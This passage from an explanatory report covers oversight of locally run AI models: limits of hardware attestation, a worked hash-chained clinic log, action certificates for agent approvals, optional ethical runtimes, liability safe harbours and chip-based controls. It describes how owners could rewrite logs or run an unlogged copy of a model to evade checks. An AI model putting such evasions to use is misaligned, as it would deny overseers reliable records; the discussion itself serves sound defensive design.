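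Intel's and AMD's protections are not meant to cover attacks that tamper with the memory hardware. Chuang and colleagues therefore warn that users "must ensure they trust their cloud", even though attestation was supposed to make that trust unnecessary. Some services now check that a server is in a guarded data centre or accept only particular chips.

Attestation still makes spying harder, because an employee who could once have copied a database may now have to tamper with a server or find a new flaw. The attacks above targeted Intel and AMD processors, not Apple's own chips, although Apple's servers at Google rely partly on Intel's. Attestation is least reliable when an outsider wants to check a machine in its owner's house, because the owner can open the case at any time and may have a reason to cheat.

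### A tamper-evident log with three entries

The owner of a local model may also hold the only copy of its log, as the clinic with the missed melanoma did. A tamper-evident log makes it harder to rewrite the past, because each entry includes the hash of the one before. Suppose the clinic's log has these entries, with invented hashes much shorter than real ones:

| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
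|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:58, letter 611, urgent | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:14, letter 612, routine | 7c1e | b042 |
| 3 | 10:31, letter 613, routine | b042 | 5f9a |

Each entry's hash covers its content and the previous entry's hash. After a complaint about letter 612, a manager changes entry 2 to "urgent", and its hash becomes 19d3. Entry 3 still contains the old hash, b042, so anyone who recalculates the hashes can detect the change. But the manager can also replace b042 with 19d3 in entry 3, whose own hash then becomes c8f7. The altered log is now consistent, and someone who has only the clinic's copy cannot detect the change.

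If the clinic had sent the hash 5f9a to a health regulator that morning, the regulator could recalculate the hashes, get c8f7 instead, and know that someone had changed the log. With hashes of realistic length, the manager has no practical way to write a false entry 2 that produces the same final hash. The regulator could also have detected the change from the original hash of entry 2, but not from the hash of entry 1, because entry 1 is still the same.

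The regulator needs to see a patient's letter only if there is a dispute. Each entry should also contain a random number, because otherwise someone could guess a short entry and check the guess against its hash. Sending one hash every evening would protect the whole day's entries, though a manager could still change them before the hash is sent. The clinic's insurer would be a poor choice to hold the hashes, because it might have to pay the patient.

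This method cannot reveal events that nobody logged. If a technician ran letter 614 through a second copy of the model with logging turned off, every hash would still match. Somebody might notice that the letter was missing from the log by comparing the log with the hospital's post. The hashes also cannot show whether an entry was true when the clinic wrote it.

Apple and WhatsApp already use public logs to record software releases, but not to record what the model told each user. A clinic could add hashes to its own log with ordinary software, as long as an outsider agreed to keep the hashes.

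### Action certificates

A log of the model's answers may not show who approved an action or what happened next. Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, proposes an "action certificate" for each consequential action, with the same format whichever model is used. Suppose the clinic's AI agent wants to send a photograph of a lesion to an outside laboratory. The system has five checkpoints:

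1. Before anything leaves the clinic, the system decides whether to allow the action, block it, try it in a simulation first or ask a person.
2. It opens a certificate for the action.
3. It records what the agent assumed, such as that the laboratory is an approved partner.
4. If the action needs approval, it waits for a person to decide and records who that was.
5. It records the outcome, even if the photograph was never sent.

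The certificate also records whether the approval could have stopped the action. Wang labels systems that report an action only after it has happened "observe only". This distinction is useful because approval is worth little after the photograph has been sent.

Wang tested the system on 24 scenarios in each of four types of software, making 96 cases. It chose the intended response in every case, compared with 58% of cases for a set of fixed rules and 38% for a simple risk score. But Wang designed both the system and the scenarios, and has not published the scenarios or the exact rules, so the perfect score is weak evidence. The certificates also contained, on average, only about 52% of the expected reports from the software running the agents, partly because some of that software could only be observed after the fact.

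When Wang removed the part that protects the records from changes, the system still made every decision correctly, but its records were no longer stable. An organisation could therefore control its agent well and still have no reliable evidence to show a court. In Wang's design, the organisation using the model keeps the certificates and has final authority. Outsiders would have to trust it unless someone else held hashes of the certificates. Wang has a working implementation, but describes stronger forms of outside verification as future work.

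### Sokhansanj's proposals for careful owners

Sokhansanj proposes an "ethical runtime environment", an optional layer of software around a local model. A therapist could set it to block answers that might harm vulnerable patients, and a researcher could have it keep an audit log. The software would check for tampering with the model and stop the model when it crossed the owner's limits, unless the owner let it continue. Buterin built something similar for himself, but this version would be for people who could not build their own. Sokhansanj acknowledges that the software might slow the model down and that people would avoid it if it were hard to use.

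This software would help a careful owner supervise a model, but it would give outsiders no information about a hostile owner, who could turn it off. Sokhansanj's second proposal gives outsiders more to examine, because open-source projects often publish their code, error reports and fine-tuning data. Communities of developers could search these for early signs of danger and certify projects that follow good practices. One research group has already built a tool that looks for ethical violations in project records on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Such oversight depends on volunteers having enough time and independence, and it can cover only public projects, not what someone does with a finished model at home.

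The third proposal, the safe harbour from liability, would cover only harm that people could not reasonably have anticipated or prevented, and only if they had taken precautions that others could verify. Ohio already offers organisations similar protection after a data breach if they had reasonable security. A safe harbour could give owners a reason to accept outside checks. For example, it could protect a clinic only if the clinic had sent a hash of its log to a regulator every day.

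Somebody would have to decide which precautions were good enough. A California bill introduced in 2025 would have given this job to organisations chosen by the state's attorney general, and Sokhansanj asks whether large technology companies would dominate their boards. Critics also say the cybersecurity laws can end up giving powerful companies blanket immunity. Sokhansanj presents all three ideas as starting points.

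### Chips that report or limit what they run

Other designs would also apply to owners who do not volunteer. Gomes proposes building controls into chips, including a design called FlexHEG. A chip could limit computing without attestation, detect which country it was in, or keep a record of training runs that a regulator could check without reading the training data. Gomes also wants an international body with a role like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

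A chip that only reports what it runs leaves local operators much more control than one that also limits what it runs. Suppose the skin clinic fine-tunes its model after the missed melanoma. The new weights no longer match any version on a regulator's list. If the chip only reports, the clinic can start using the corrected model that afternoon, and the regulator can ask about it later. If the chip runs only listed models, the clinic has to wait for approval, so it loses the power to change its model on its own, which was one of the main reasons to run it locally.

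The main objection to chip-based controls is that whoever holds the keys or writes the list gains power over other people's machines. A government with authority over a chipmaker might be able to stop models running inside foreign hospitals, much as the American export order stopped two of Anthropic's hosted models. A chip that reported its use could also expose a journalist who had chosen a local model to avoid her government.

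An international body might make this power harder to abuse, but countries would have to agree on who ran it. Limiting the controls to the most powerful chips would exempt the journalist's laptop, but it would also exempt the offenders' gaming computers. The chips would also have to withstand physical tampering by owners with plenty of time.

Intel, AMD and Nvidia already sell server chips that can attest to what they run, whereas the limits Gomes describes are proposals. A clinic whose server had one of these chips could voluntarily use attestation to show a regulator each month that it was still running the model it had tested. It could change the model at any time if it was willing to explain why.
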